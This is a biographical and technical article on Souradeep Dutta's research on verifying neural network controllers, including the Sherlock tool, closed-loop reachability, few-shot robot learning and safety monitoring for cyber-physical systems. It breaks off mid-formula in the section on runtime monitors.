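# Souradeep Dutta: a research career from neural network verification at Boulder to Penn and British Columbia

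## Career, collaborators and the problem he works on

Souradeep Dutta is a computer engineer who works on making neural networks dependable enough to use in physical machines such as aircraft, robots and medical devices. He is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He lists his interests as reinforcement learning, artificial intelligence, cyber-physical systems and formal methods. A cyber-physical system, such as an insulin pump or a self-driving car, uses software to sense and control something physical. Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers specified. Much of Dutta's research applies formal methods to cyber-physical systems whose software includes a neural network, a program that learned its behaviour from examples.

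### Career and collaborators

Dutta studied instrumentation and electronics engineering at Jadavpur University in Kolkata, his home city. He moved to the United States in 2016, according to *Trustworthy AI* (2023), a profile from the PRECISE Center at the University of Pennsylvania, where he later worked. He earned his doctorate in electrical, computer and energy engineering at the University of Colorado Boulder. Sriram Sankaranarayanan advised him there, and he belonged to CUPLV, the university's programming languages and verification group. On his old personal page, Dutta describes the subject of his thesis as "generating explanations and building verification engines for deep neural networks". The verification tool Sherlock dates from these years.

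In the summer of 2017 he visited the Computer Science Laboratory of SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, where Ashish Tiwari and Susmit Jha co-advised him. He then wrote three papers with Tiwari, Jha and Sankaranarayanan. *Output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2018) is about computing an interval that contains every output a network can give for a set of inputs. *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) is about networks that control a physical system. The third paper, also co-written with Taisa Kushner, presents Sherlock.

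Dutta went to Penn in 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher under Insup Lee, who directs the PRECISE Center (Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering). Lee has been his most regular co-author since. Dutta has worked with Kaustubh Sridhar, Dinesh Jayaraman and Lee on robots and game-playing agents that learn new tasks from a few demonstrations. He also wrote a paper on monitoring a system's safety while it runs in conditions its training did not cover, with Vivian Lin, Ramneet Kaur, Yahan Yang, Yiannis Kantaros, Anirban Roy, Oleg Sokolsky, Lee and his former SRI adviser Jha. The paper was nominated for the best paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (PRECISE Center, 2025).

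The date of his move to Vancouver is less certain because his UBC faculty page doesn't give one. In October 2023 he was looking for an academic post, and his personal page, which still describes him as a Penn postdoc, lists him as on the job market for autumn 2024. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta et al., 2024), published in December 2024, lists both universities as his affiliations, while *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta et al., 2025), published in August 2025, lists only UBC. He therefore probably moved in the second half of 2024, but authors sometimes update their affiliations in later versions of a paper, so early 2025 is also possible.

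At UBC he is a member of CAIDA, the university's main organisation for AI research. Its member list, *Researchers Focused on Fundamental Methods in AI*, lists "trustworthy artificial intelligence" first among his interests, ahead of reinforcement learning and robotics. He is also on the team of a two-year teaching project that began in April 2026 under Tim Salcudean, a UBC roboticist. UBC's *Bridging Theory and Practice* puts the first year's funding at C$105,932. The money goes towards research-grade robot arms and the software to use them in courses, so students can try control and machine-learning algorithms on real hardware as well as in simulation.

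### What it means to guarantee a neural network

Dutta's early work deals with ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is a straight line with one bend, so the network as a whole is a piecewise linear function, whose graph is made of flat pieces that meet at edges. A neural network controller takes the state of a physical system as input and outputs the command for it.

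Take the cruise control of a car. The input, s, is the shortfall in speed: the target speed minus the actual speed, in metres per second. The output, u, is the throttle command, as a percentage of full throttle. The engineers want u to stay between 0 and 100 for every shortfall from −10 to 10. A toy network with two units would do:

u = 20 · max(s, 0) − 20 · max(s − 4, 0)

When the car is at or above its target speed, both units output zero and the throttle stays closed. As the shortfall grows from 0 to 4, the first unit opens the throttle to 80 percent. Beyond 4, the second unit cancels any further rise. The network's output therefore ranges from 0 to 80, which is within the limits.

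An engineer could also try to establish this by testing, which means feeding in some values of s and checking u each time. But suppose that the network had three more units, which together add this term to the output:

60,000 · [max(s − 3.001, 0) − 2 · max(s − 3.002, 0) + max(s − 3.003, 0)]

The term is zero for every shortfall except those between 3.001 and 3.003. At exactly 3.002 it adds 60 points, and the network outputs a throttle of 120 percent. Testing shortfalls from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.01 takes 2,001 tests, and the network passes all of them. Few trained networks would have a spike this crude, but real controllers take more than one input, and the gaps between tests grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Ten sensor readings with only 100 values each make 10²⁰ combinations.

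Verification means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, rather than testing some of them. One method passes the whole set through the network at once, as intervals. In the two-unit network, when s lies between −10 and 10, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 10 and the second's between 0 and 6. Combining the extremes gives a lowest possible throttle of 20 · 0 − 20 · 6 = −120 and a highest of 20 · 10 − 20 · 0 = 200.

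This calculation is sound, meaning that the computed bounds always contain the true values, though they may be wider. Here they are too wide to be useful, because an interval from −120 to 200 cannot rule out a throttle of 150 percent, although the network never produces one. The upper bound requires the first unit to be at 10 while the second is at 0, and no single value of s does both. A sharper method takes into account that both units read the same s, arrives at 0 to 80, and so proves the property. This is easy for two units. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active units, and checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible as n grows. The practical difficulty is to get bounds tight enough to prove something with a practical amount of computation.

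Soundness matters because an unsound method can certify a dangerous controller as safe. A sound method with loose bounds may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, but this is only a nuisance.

A proof that the throttle stays within its limits does not show that the car will never hit the one in front. Each command changes the speed, and the new speed becomes the controller's next input. To prove anything about collisions, an engineer has to analyse the controller and the car together over time, as a closed loop, and compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from a given set of starting states. Errors in the bounds at one step carry into the next and can accumulate. The proof also relies on equations for how the car moves, so it holds for the real car only as far as those equations are accurate.

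Controllers that work from camera images pose a different problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images of a road the way an engineer can write down the set of speeds between 0 and 50 metres per second. What people can reasonably expect of the network depends on how closely the images it receives in use resemble the ones it was trained on. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and snow on the lens or the road is enough to cause it.

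### Public statements on trustworthy AI

The snowy road example comes from the PRECISE Center's October 2023 profile, the fullest public account of how Dutta sees his own work. Snow corrupts the images that a self-driving car receives, and the corruption tends to last for more than one frame, which gives the system time to respond. Dutta described "computing some semantic preserving transformation to the data", which means changing how the images look without changing what they show, so that they resemble the training data again. He added, "We discovered that this has a positive impact on the accuracy of subsequent tasks." This claim is more modest than one a proof would support, because it concerns better average performance.

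He spoke more boldly about Sherlock, saying that with it "we were able to prove correctness of Airborne Collision Avoidance systems", along with models for robots and for medical devices such as the artificial pancreas. A verification tool proves only the particular properties that its users write down, for a network and, in the closed loop, for equations that model the aircraft or the patient. Engineers and doctors have to judge whether those properties are all that safety requires.

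Dutta also told the centre that he had proposed "memory-based deep neural networks for guaranteed learning outcomes". In his papers, a memory is a stored training example that represents the data around it. He mentioned one application, classifying electrocardiograms to predict heart conditions. The PRECISE Center reported another, grading acne from images, in which Penn's medical school took part. The centre also listed two other projects, one to make AI systems conform to common-sense facts that large models often miss, and one to check the safety of "black box" systems, whose inner workings cannot be inspected.

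The centre itself wrote the profile's more sweeping lines, including the title phrase about "taming the beast" and the call for AI that is "above all, trustworthy". In his quoted remarks, Dutta discusses methods and applications and does not mention regulation or catastrophic risk from AI. He appears to use "trustworthy" much as an aviation or medical-device engineer would.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

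His papers from the time of the move to UBC take a different approach to unfamiliar conditions. In *REGENT*, Sridhar and colleagues asked how an agent could act in an environment it had never encountered, given only a few expert demonstrations and no further training. They began with Retrieve and Play, a method that uses no neural network policy. At each step, it finds the state in the demonstrations most similar to the current one and repeats what the expert did there. Across a range of games and simulated robot tasks, it matched or outperformed the leading generalist agents of the time, which suggests that those agents were limited by more than the size of their models and training sets.

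REGENT adds a network to this and blends the two:

action = w · (retrieved action) + (1 − w) · (network's action), with w = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance between the present state and its nearest match, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sridhar and colleagues set λ to 10. At a distance of 0, the weight w is 1 and the agent copies the expert. At 0.1, w is about 0.37, and at 0.5 it is below 0.01, so the network's output determines the action almost entirely. The network's inputs include 19 retrieved examples as well as the present state, and it was trained to use them. REGENT, with 138.6 million parameters, outperformed JAT, an open-source generalist agent with 192.7 million, in environments new to both. It did so even when JAT had extra training on demonstrations from those environments.

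*RICL* applied the idea to real robots. It started from π0-FAST-DROID, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Models of this type do not naturally learn from examples placed in their input, so Sridhar and colleagues retrained the language part of the model on 400 demonstrations of picking things up and placing them, each time also giving it four similar moments from other demonstrations. A user could then teach the robot a new task by supplying 20 demonstrations for it to draw on, without changing the model's parameters.

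They tested the retrained model on eight tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements, ten times each. Told to pick up a toy Poké Ball, the original model reached for a nearby rubber duck, while the retrained one moved the ball. Complete successes rose from 2 of 80 trials (2.5 percent) to 25 (31.25 percent), and the share of trials with at least partial success rose from 21.25 to 83.75 percent. Later papers have built on the method. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (2026), for example, starts from the observation that robot models of this kind often remain unreliable under distribution shift.

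The gain is large for someone who wants robots to be teachable, but the evidence is of a much weaker kind than in Dutta's verification work. In 80 trials on one type of robot arm, the improved model still failed to finish the task 55 times. The blending formula makes the robot rely on an expert's example when one is nearby, but it doesn't limit what the network may do when none is.

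## Doctoral work at Boulder: the Sherlock verification tool

Sherlock, the tool from Dutta's doctoral years, computes output ranges for ReLU networks. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) described the method and its first tests in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*.

The user supplies a network, a set of inputs described by linear inequalities (for example, every shortfall in speed from −10 to 10) and a tolerance, δ. Sherlock returns an interval that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. The interval's upper end is at most δ above the largest output, and its lower end is at most δ below the smallest. Interval arithmetic doesn't let the user limit how loose the bounds are.

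### How Sherlock computes a range

To find the upper bound, Sherlock alternates between a cheap search and an expensive one. (The lower bound works the same way, downwards.)

The fast search starts at some input and tries to increase the network's output. Sherlock first finds which units are on at that input. The network is linear over the inputs that keep the same units on, so Sherlock can find the highest output among them by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It then repeats the step from the input that gave that output, and stops when it cannot increase the output any further.

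That point may be a minor peak, with a higher one elsewhere. Sherlock therefore adds δ to the height it has reached and uses a solver to look for any input, anywhere in the set, whose output is at least that high. It gives the solver a mixed integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here there is one such variable, t, for each ReLU, and it can only be 0 or 1. If a is the weighted sum entering a unit and z is the unit's output, the constraints are:

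z ≥ a,  z ≤ a + M·t,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ M·(1 − t)

M is a constant larger than any possible value in the network. When t is 0, the first two constraints force z to equal a, and the third prevents a from being negative, so the unit is on. When t is 1, the last two force z to be 0, and the first prevents a from being positive, so the unit is off. The constraints describe the network exactly, without the overestimation that interval arithmetic introduces.

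If the solver finds a suitable input, the local search resumes from there. If none exists, Sherlock stops and returns the value of the last local maximum plus δ.

Take the network y = max(x, 0) + 3 · max(−x, 0), for x from −1 to 2. Its graph is a lopsided V, with a peak of 2 at the right-hand end and a peak of 3 at the left. With δ = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At x = 1 only the first unit is on, and y rises with x. The search climbs to x = 2, where y = 2, and stops.
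2. The solver looks for an input with y of at least 2.1. It finds x = −0.8, where y = 2.4.
3. At x = −0.8 only the second unit is on, and y rises as x falls. The search climbs to x = −1, where y = 3.
4. The solver looks for an input with y of at least 3.1. There is none, so Sherlock certifies 3.1 as the upper bound.

Interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 5 for the same network.

The result is always within δ of the true maximum. The last peak is the output for an actual input, so the maximum is at least that high. The solver has also shown that no input reaches the peak plus δ, so the maximum lies between the two. The procedure has to end because the network's output has a maximum over the set and each new round starts at least δ higher than the last peak. In the example, it could take at most (3 − 1)/0.1 = 20 rounds, and it takes two.

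The guarantee depends entirely on the solver's last search. A faulty solver could make the answer wrong, while a poor climb only makes the process take longer. Sherlock uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that calculates with rounded numbers, so the proof holds to within small numerical tolerances.

A solver could also look for the maximum directly, without any climbing. In *Sherlock*, a 2019 overview of the tool, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16 networks. On a single processor core, the plain solver was faster on eight of the ten networks with up to 1,000 neurons, but Sherlock was faster on all six larger ones. On a network of 3,057 neurons, Sherlock took 1 hour 7 minutes and the plain solver took 15 hours. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, since Sherlock took almost six hours on a network of 3,822 neurons but three and a half minutes on the largest,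 which had 6,845.

### Tests against Reluplex and DeepGO

The main rival in 2017 was Reluplex, a solver by Guy Katz and colleagues that decides whether a ReLU network can satisfy a set of constraints. Reluplex does not compute ranges directly, so Dutta and colleagues ran it repeatedly on narrower and narrower intervals until they had the range to within 0.01. They set Sherlock's tolerance at 0.001.

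They trained six networks to imitate known functions of two inputs and gave Reluplex an hour for each network. A year later, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska added running times for their own tool, DeepGO, in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018).

| Neurons | Hidden layers | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
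| 200 | 1 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 500 | 1 | 17.8 s | timed out | 6.8 s |
| 500 | 1 | 7.6 s | timed out | 5.3 s |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 min 58 s | timed out | 1.8 s |
| 1,500 | 6 | 9 min 48 s | timed out | 15.1 s |

Sherlock solved all six within ten minutes each, while Reluplex timed out on four. The hardware probably explains part of that gap. The 2017 tests ran on a three-core laptop. When Dutta and colleagues later used a 24-core server, Reluplex finished two 500-neuron networks in about 12 and 16 minutes, while Sherlock took seconds on each.

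Random networks with ten inputs and 250 neurons were much harder. With a limit of 20 minutes, Sherlock solved 99 out of 100 networks in which about 5 percent of the connections had a non-zero weight. It solved 8 at 20 percent and none at 50 percent. Reluplex solved 32 of the sparsest networks and none of the others. Sherlock could handle 1,500 neurons in the trained networks, but these had only two inputs and imitated fairly simple functions, so they probably gave the solver far fewer combinations to rule out.

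The 2017 paper also includes two examples closer to practical use. Sherlock showed that the command from a controller with 500 neurons stays between −2.69 and 3.00 whenever each of the three state variables is between −0.5 and 0.5. The other network recognises handwritten digits by giving each digit a score and choosing the highest. Dutta and colleagues took an image of a 5 and allowed a range of changes to a block of 5 by 10 pixels in its top left corner. Across all those changes, the score for 5 never fell below 9.62 and no other digit's score rose above 5.71, so the network always classifies the image as a 5. The proof covers only changes to that corner of that one image.

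DeepGO instead relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the output at one input is 2 and the limit is 3 per unit, the output half a unit away cannot exceed 3.5. By sampling enough points, DeepGO closes in on the maximum without representing each neuron. The amount of computation it needs depends on the number of inputs that vary, and it can handle types of network that Sherlock cannot.

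Ruan and colleagues reported that their tool, DeepGO, was 36 times as fast as Sherlock. The figure compares average times, and the two largest networks dominate Sherlock's average. On the other four, DeepGO was between 1.4 and 4.8 times as fast. They trained their own six networks on the same functions and took Sherlock's times from the 2017 paper, so the comparison was indirect. They also described those times as coming from a 23-core workstation, but that paper attributes them to the laptop. The tests also suited DeepGO because the networks had only two inputs. The results do suggest that DeepGO performs better than Sherlock on networks with many neurons and few inputs, but the 36-fold figure is not a reliable measure of the difference.

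To run faster, DeepGO can estimate the Lipschitz constant from the slopes measured so far, multiplied by a safety factor. If it has missed a steep section, the estimate may be too low and the guaranteed bound may be wrong.

### From one command to a closed loop

A safety proof has to cover the closed loop of controller and physical system, because an output range covers only one command. *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* began to address this in 2018 by using a second neural network to stand in for the physical system. Sherlock could then treat several steps of the controller and the system as one long network. Dutta, Jha and colleagues proved that seven simulated systems, with two to four state variables each, would reach a target region and stay there. The stand-in networks had learned from simulations, so the proofs hold for the original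 equations only as far as the networks approximate them accurately.

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) worked directly with the equations. Xin Chen, of the University of Dayton, co-developed Flow*, a program that computes reachable sets for differential equations. The obvious approach, alternating between Flow* and Sherlock, failed on every benchmark they tried. In this approach, Flow* computed the states the system could be in when the next command was due, Sherlock computed the range of possible commands, and Flow* continued from there.

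For example, suppose x is a system's distance from its target, the controller's command is u = −x, and each step changes x to x + 0.5u. Every step then halves the distance. If x starts between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and between −0.25 and 0.25 after two.

If only the range of u is passed on, the analysis has x and u each between −1 and 1, with nothing to connect them. It has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, although the controller would never give that command in that state. The computed range for x grows to between −1.5 and 1.5 after one step, and to between −2.25 and 2.25 after two. The bounds are still sound, but after ten steps they are useless because they reach almost 58 in each direction, while the real system is within 0.001 of its target.

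The remedy is to pass on a formula for u in terms of x, along with a limit on the formula's error. If the formula is u = −x, with an error of at most 0.01, the computed range after one step is −0.505 to 0.505, and the bounds shrink almost as fast as the true range.

Dutta and colleagues computed a new formula of this kind for every command. They sampled states from the current reachable set, recorded the network's output for each, and fitted a polynomial, usually of degree 2. Fitting carries no guarantee, so they then had to bound the largest gap between the polynomial and the network. Solvers could not handle that problem directly even for tiny networks, so they approximated the polynomial with flat pieces, to within a known tolerance, and used Sherlock's method to find the largest gap between those pieces and the network. The sum of the tolerance and this gap is a sound bound on the polynomial's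 error, however poor the original fit. Flow* then used the polynomial and its error bound to compute the motion up to the next command.

Their main example is TORA, a standard test problem in which a motor swings a weight to steady a cart on a spring. It has four state variables, and the controller has 300 neurons and issues one command per unit of time. With each starting value known to within 0.01, the method based on output ranges broke down after 2 control steps. The polynomial method gave tight bounds for all 20 steps they wanted and could have gone further. In a version with starting ranges ten times as wide, the first formula was:

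u = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄, plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001

The error was at most 0.018, so over that small region 300 neurons computed little more than a weighted sum. The 20-step analysis took 37 seconds on a laptop. The largest system in the paper, a model of a four-rotor drone, had 17 state variables.

The authors noted that a large set of starting states makes the approximation worse or requires a polynomial of higher degree. The method can also lose control of its error bounds when nearby trajectories move apart before coming together again. Splitting the states into smaller sets helps with this second problem, but it can require a lot of computation for a large model. Both limitations matter in practice because a proof that assumes the starting position is known to within a hundredth of a unit covers very little of what a machine may encounter.

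### The artificial pancreas and the claim of 2023

The same 0/1 constraints can also help choose a controller's commands. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan used them to select insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. They trained networks to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of glucose and insulin readings. One network predicted the average, and others predicted high and low values that the true level should rarely fall outside. The solver searched for doses that would bring the average close to a target while keeping the high and low predictions within safe limits.

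The clinical data covered 40 nights for each of 17 patients, but the controller was tested only in simulation, in 2,580 runs. Glucose was in the healthy range 69 percent of the time when networks simulated the patients, and 93 percent of the time with an established mathematical model of the body. Dutta and colleagues acknowledged that the networks simulating patients had learned from the same data as the controller's own, which could have inflated the results.

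The PRECISE Center's 2023 profile includes Dutta's claim about Sherlock's proofs but does not give the properties, inputs or time spans involved. The pancreas paper is about choosing doses, and its safety limits are predictions, so a patient's actual glucose may sometimes fall outside them. Range analysis can prove narrower facts about a glucose model, such as that it never predicts higher glucose after more insulin, but that does not make a controller safe.

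The collision avoidance claim is harder to trace, because neither the 2017 paper nor the 2019 overview reports such a proof. Ruan and colleagues also found no Sherlock results for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system whose networks are a common test for verification tools. Katz and colleagues had verified a network of this kind with Reluplex. Dutta may have been referring to work in his thesis or elsewhere, but "correctness" is a stronger word than these papers support.

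The polynomial method serves both parts of the thesis topic, explanation and verification. Each polynomial is a short, readable formula that approximates what the controller does in one region, with a guaranteed limit on its error.

### The 2019 competition

In 2019 the developers of Sherlock, NNV and Verisig tried their tools on a shared set of closed-loop problems at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification software. Dutta co-authored the report of the results, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019). NNV came from Vanderbilt University and Verisig from Penn. Verisig's creators included Insup Lee, Dutta's future adviser.

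Sherlock had results on four of the five benchmarks, more than NNV or Verisig. Three of those four, including TORA, came from Dutta's own paper with Chen and Sankaranarayanan. NNV had results on two and ran out of memory on one of the Sherlock problems. Verisig could not analyse ReLU networks, so its team retrained controllers with smoother units for the two problems it attempted. The organisers did not rank the tools, and a ranking would have meant little on such an uneven set of problems.

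The fourth benchmark was a cruise control problem from outside Dutta's group. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the tool has to prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. Sherlock did this in under four seconds of computing, but only for the closest twentieth of the front car's possible starting positions, which were presumably the hardest. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted that the rest could be handled piece by piece.

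Sherlock had no result on the remaining benchmark, cart-pole, in which a cart must balance a pole. The controller can only push left or right at full force. Whenever the analysis cannot determine the direction, it has to follow both possibilities, and the number of paths multiplies. Only Verisig verified any of the four-second run. It covered half a second for part of the starting set, which it had to split into 100 pieces that took about 16 minutes each.

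None of the controllers in the competition had more than a thousand neurons. In a 2018 poster, *Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan had already acknowledged that the networks in autonomous systems were much larger than verification tools could handle. In the 2019 overview, Dutta and colleagues said they were working to scale up from a few thousand neurons to hundreds of thousands. Developers have since applied newer tools to much larger networks, and they compare these tools at ARCH-COMP and at VNN-COMP, a competition for standalone networks that began in 2020.

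## Safety guarantees for systems too large to verify exactly

The drone model in Dutta's 2019 closed-loop work had 17 state variables, whereas a simulated humanoid robot needs 47 numbers to describe its initial state. Methods that compute reachable sets do not scale to systems of that size. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023) started from this limitation in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*. Engineers usually study such systems by running a simulator many times and drawing statistical conclusions. Dutta and colleagues wanted those conclusions to hold even if operating conditions changed.

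### Proof and probability

The cruise-control network with the narrow spike, from the first section, shows how the two kinds of guarantee differ. A proof over all inputs would fail for that network, because its throttle command exceeds 100 percent when the shortfall in speed is very close to 3.002. But if every shortfall from −10 to 10 is equally likely, the chance of exceeding the limit is only about 1 in 30,000, so a guarantee that the throttle stays within its limits with at least 95 percent probability would hold. That guarantee would no longer hold for a car that spent most of its time at a shortfall of 3.002.

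*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, credits them with handling random disturbances well and working on any type of network. It also advises readers to check where the probabilities come from. Sometimes the problem supplies them because the data are random, and sometimes the analyst treats every input as equally likely.

Conformal prediction, the technique in the survey's title, uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose an engineer has recorded 60 prediction errors and sorted them by size. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th smallest is therefore at least 58 in 61, or just over 95 percent. This works for any predictor, although a bad one gives a large bound. The guarantee no longer applies under distribution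 shift, when the next case comes from a different source than the first 60.

### Imprecise neural networks

Dutta and colleagues treat the robot, its controller and the physics as a black box. They choose a starting state, run the simulation to the end and record a score. In their experiments, the score is the average reward per time step, where reward is the number the controller was trained to increase. They begin with 200 random starting states.

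They then train three small networks, which they call an imprecise neural network, to predict the score from the starting state. The highest of the three predictions serves as an upper bound on the score and the lowest as a lower bound. The training loss is the square of any amount by which a real score falls outside the bounds, plus β times the width between them, where β is a small constant. The width term discourages needlessly wide bounds.

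The three networks tend to disagree where they have seen little data. Sherlock searches for the starting state where the gap between the bounds is widest, and the simulator runs 200 more times from a small region around it. The networks then train again on the enlarged data. After 20 rounds and a total of 4,200 runs, Sherlock finds the lowest value of the lower bound in the explored regions. Sherlock analyses only the three stand-in networks, which have 100 neurons each, so the size of the real system matters much less.

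The probability comes from the training penalty. At the minimum of that penalty, raising the upper bound slightly reduces the penalty for overshooting by as much as it increases the penalty for width, which happens when scores overshoot the bound by β/2 on average. Since the overshoot is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it can reach λβ in at most 1/(2λ) of runs. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound. With λ set to 20, at most 2.5 percent of scores fall 20β or more beyond each bound, so moving both bounds outwards by 20β leaves at least 95 percent of scores between them. A run will therefore score at least Sherlock's minimum less 20β with a probability of at least 95 percent, on average over the starting states.

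Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this guarantee holds for a whole family of distributions. A fraction 1 − α of the starting states must come from a blend of uniform distributions over the explored regions, but the remaining α can come from anywhere in the starting set. A convex set of distributions, which includes every blend of its members, is called a credal set. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) give the example of two bell curves and all their blends. They argue that using a single distribution implies more knowledge than people usually have. Nobody can tell from a few tosses whether a coin is biased, and a set of possible biases can represent that ignorance. They acknowledge that working with sets requires more computation.

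The tests covered ten simulated systems from the MuJoCo collection, from a pendulum with 4 input dimensions to the humanoid with 47. Dutta and colleagues checked each bound against 20,000 new runs, with starting states spread evenly over the starting set. At every value of β tested, at least 99.1 percent of runs scored above the bound. But high coverage can also mean that a bound is too cautious. For a running robot called Half-Cheetah, the bound was 3.97 with β at 0.0001 and 9.10 with β at 0.001. At least 99.8 percent of runs scored above the bound in both cases, so the lower bound was far more cautious than necessary. Dutta and colleagues leave the best choice of β to future work.

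They also compared their intervals with conformal prediction under a mild distribution shift. The ordinary version missed its 95 percent target on six of the ten systems, with coverage as low as 91 percent, while the imprecise networks covered at least 99 percent on all ten. Ordinary conformal prediction fell slightly short on four systems even without any shift, so the shift explains only part of the difference. Robust conformal prediction, which allows for a stated amount of shift, reached 95 percent on every system at one of its settings, and its intervals were narrower than those of the imprecise networks on seven of the ten.

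Dutta and colleagues reply that the robust variant requires the user to know the size of the shift in advance, and their method does not. This is an advantage, but the user still has to choose α, and the paper lists no value for it among the experimental settings.

Unlike a proof, the method allows up to one run in twenty to score below the bound, by any amount. The theorem assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the penalty under the worst distribution in the family. Ordinary training on 4,200 runs can only approximate this, so the test results are better evidence for the method than the theorem alone. Co-author Ivan Ruchkin of the University of Florida presented the work in 2025 at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems (TEA Lab's *Jordan and Ivan present at CPS-IoT Week 2025*).

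### Controllers that read images

A network that steers by camera has thousands of inputs, even if the machine it controls has only a few state variables. In *Bridging Dimensions* (2023), Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, including Dutta and Ruchkin, dealt with this by sampling only the part of the problem that no tool could analyse exhaustively.

The image controllers that Geng and colleagues studied take a 64-by-64-pixel picture and a velocity as input. Sherlock and similar tools cannot handle that many inputs, so the team trained much smaller networks, with two layers of 20 neurons, to give the same commands from the state variables alone. They trained these networks to imitate the image controller closely and to have a low Lipschitz constant, because verification tools give tighter bounds for networks whose output changes slowly with the input. One small network rarely imitated the image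 controller well everywhere, so the team usually divided the starting states into regions and trained several networks.

POLAR, a tool that builds on Flow*, then computed reachable sets for the small controllers. These sets are sound for those controllers but do not cover the image controller, which behaves slightly differently. Geng and colleagues picked 60 random starting states in each region, ran both controllers from each one and recorded the greatest distance between the two paths. By the conformal rule, the 58th smallest distance is the 95 percent bound. They widened the reachable sets by that amount and checked whether the result lay entirely inside the goal. In a second version, they measured the gap between the two controllers' commands and widened the range of commands instead.

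They tested both versions on a pendulum, a cart-pole and an underpowered car that has to climb a hill. To judge the answers, they divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as safe if all ten simulated runs from it reached the goal. The table shows the percentage of safe cells that each method verified.

| System | Conformal prediction alone | Reachable sets widened by path gap | Reachable sets widened by command gap |
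|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6 | 79.4 | 40.5 |
| Mountain car | 46.9 | 72.1 | 26.6 |
| Cart-pole | 67.0 | 74.5 | 72.4 |

Measuring the gap between paths worked best on all three systems. At least 97.9 percent of the cells that version labeled safe were in fact safe. The command version did worse because the error allowed in each command adds up over a run, much as it did when Dutta first tried to connect Sherlock to Flow*. Each system took about six hours to verify.

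Geng and colleagues guarantee that, with at least 95 percent probability, the widened set contains every state the image controller can reach. Their sampling supports only a weaker guarantee, because the 58th smallest distance is a bound for one new starting state drawn at random. About one start in twenty could still lead outside the widened set. They concede that sampling from a fixed distribution "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification", and suggest that a solver might one day bound the gap between the two controllers exhaustively, which would restore a full proof.

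The method also needs training data that pairs each image with the machine's true state, so engineers must first run the machine in a laboratory with extra sensors. When Geng presented the work at the 2024 International Symposium on Formal Methods in Milan, the audience was curious about this link between states and images, according to TEA Lab's *Yuang presents high-dimensional reachability at FM*. In the paper, Geng and colleagues tested the link by adding random errors to the state before generating each image. With the larger errors in their published results, the share of safe mountain-car cells they could verify fell from 72 to 42 percent, but the "safe" verdicts remained about as reliable. The lab has since published a longer version in a journal.

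### Predicting danger while the system runs

Both methods analyze the machine before it goes into use. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tracks a system as it runs and raises an alarm when it predicts trouble. The paper was nominated for the 2025 best paper award, which went to a study of automated vehicles in live freeway traffic (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt researchers get top honors at cyber-physical systems conference*, 2025).

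Many earlier monitors, including some that Dutta helped to design, look for inputs unlike the training data. Lin and colleagues argue that unfamiliar conditions are often harmless. They trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, but the pole stayed up.

Their monitor therefore predicts whether a vehicle will stay safe. A network takes the vehicle's last five states and predicts the next five. The monitor uses these predictions to calculate how close the vehicle will come to any obstacle, then subtracts the required clearance. A negative result means a predicted violation. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor sets a safety margin based on its recent errors and raises an alarm whenever the result is smaller than that margin.

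The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès that does not require new cases to come from the same source as old ones. The monitor adjusts its permitted error rate, δₜ, after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

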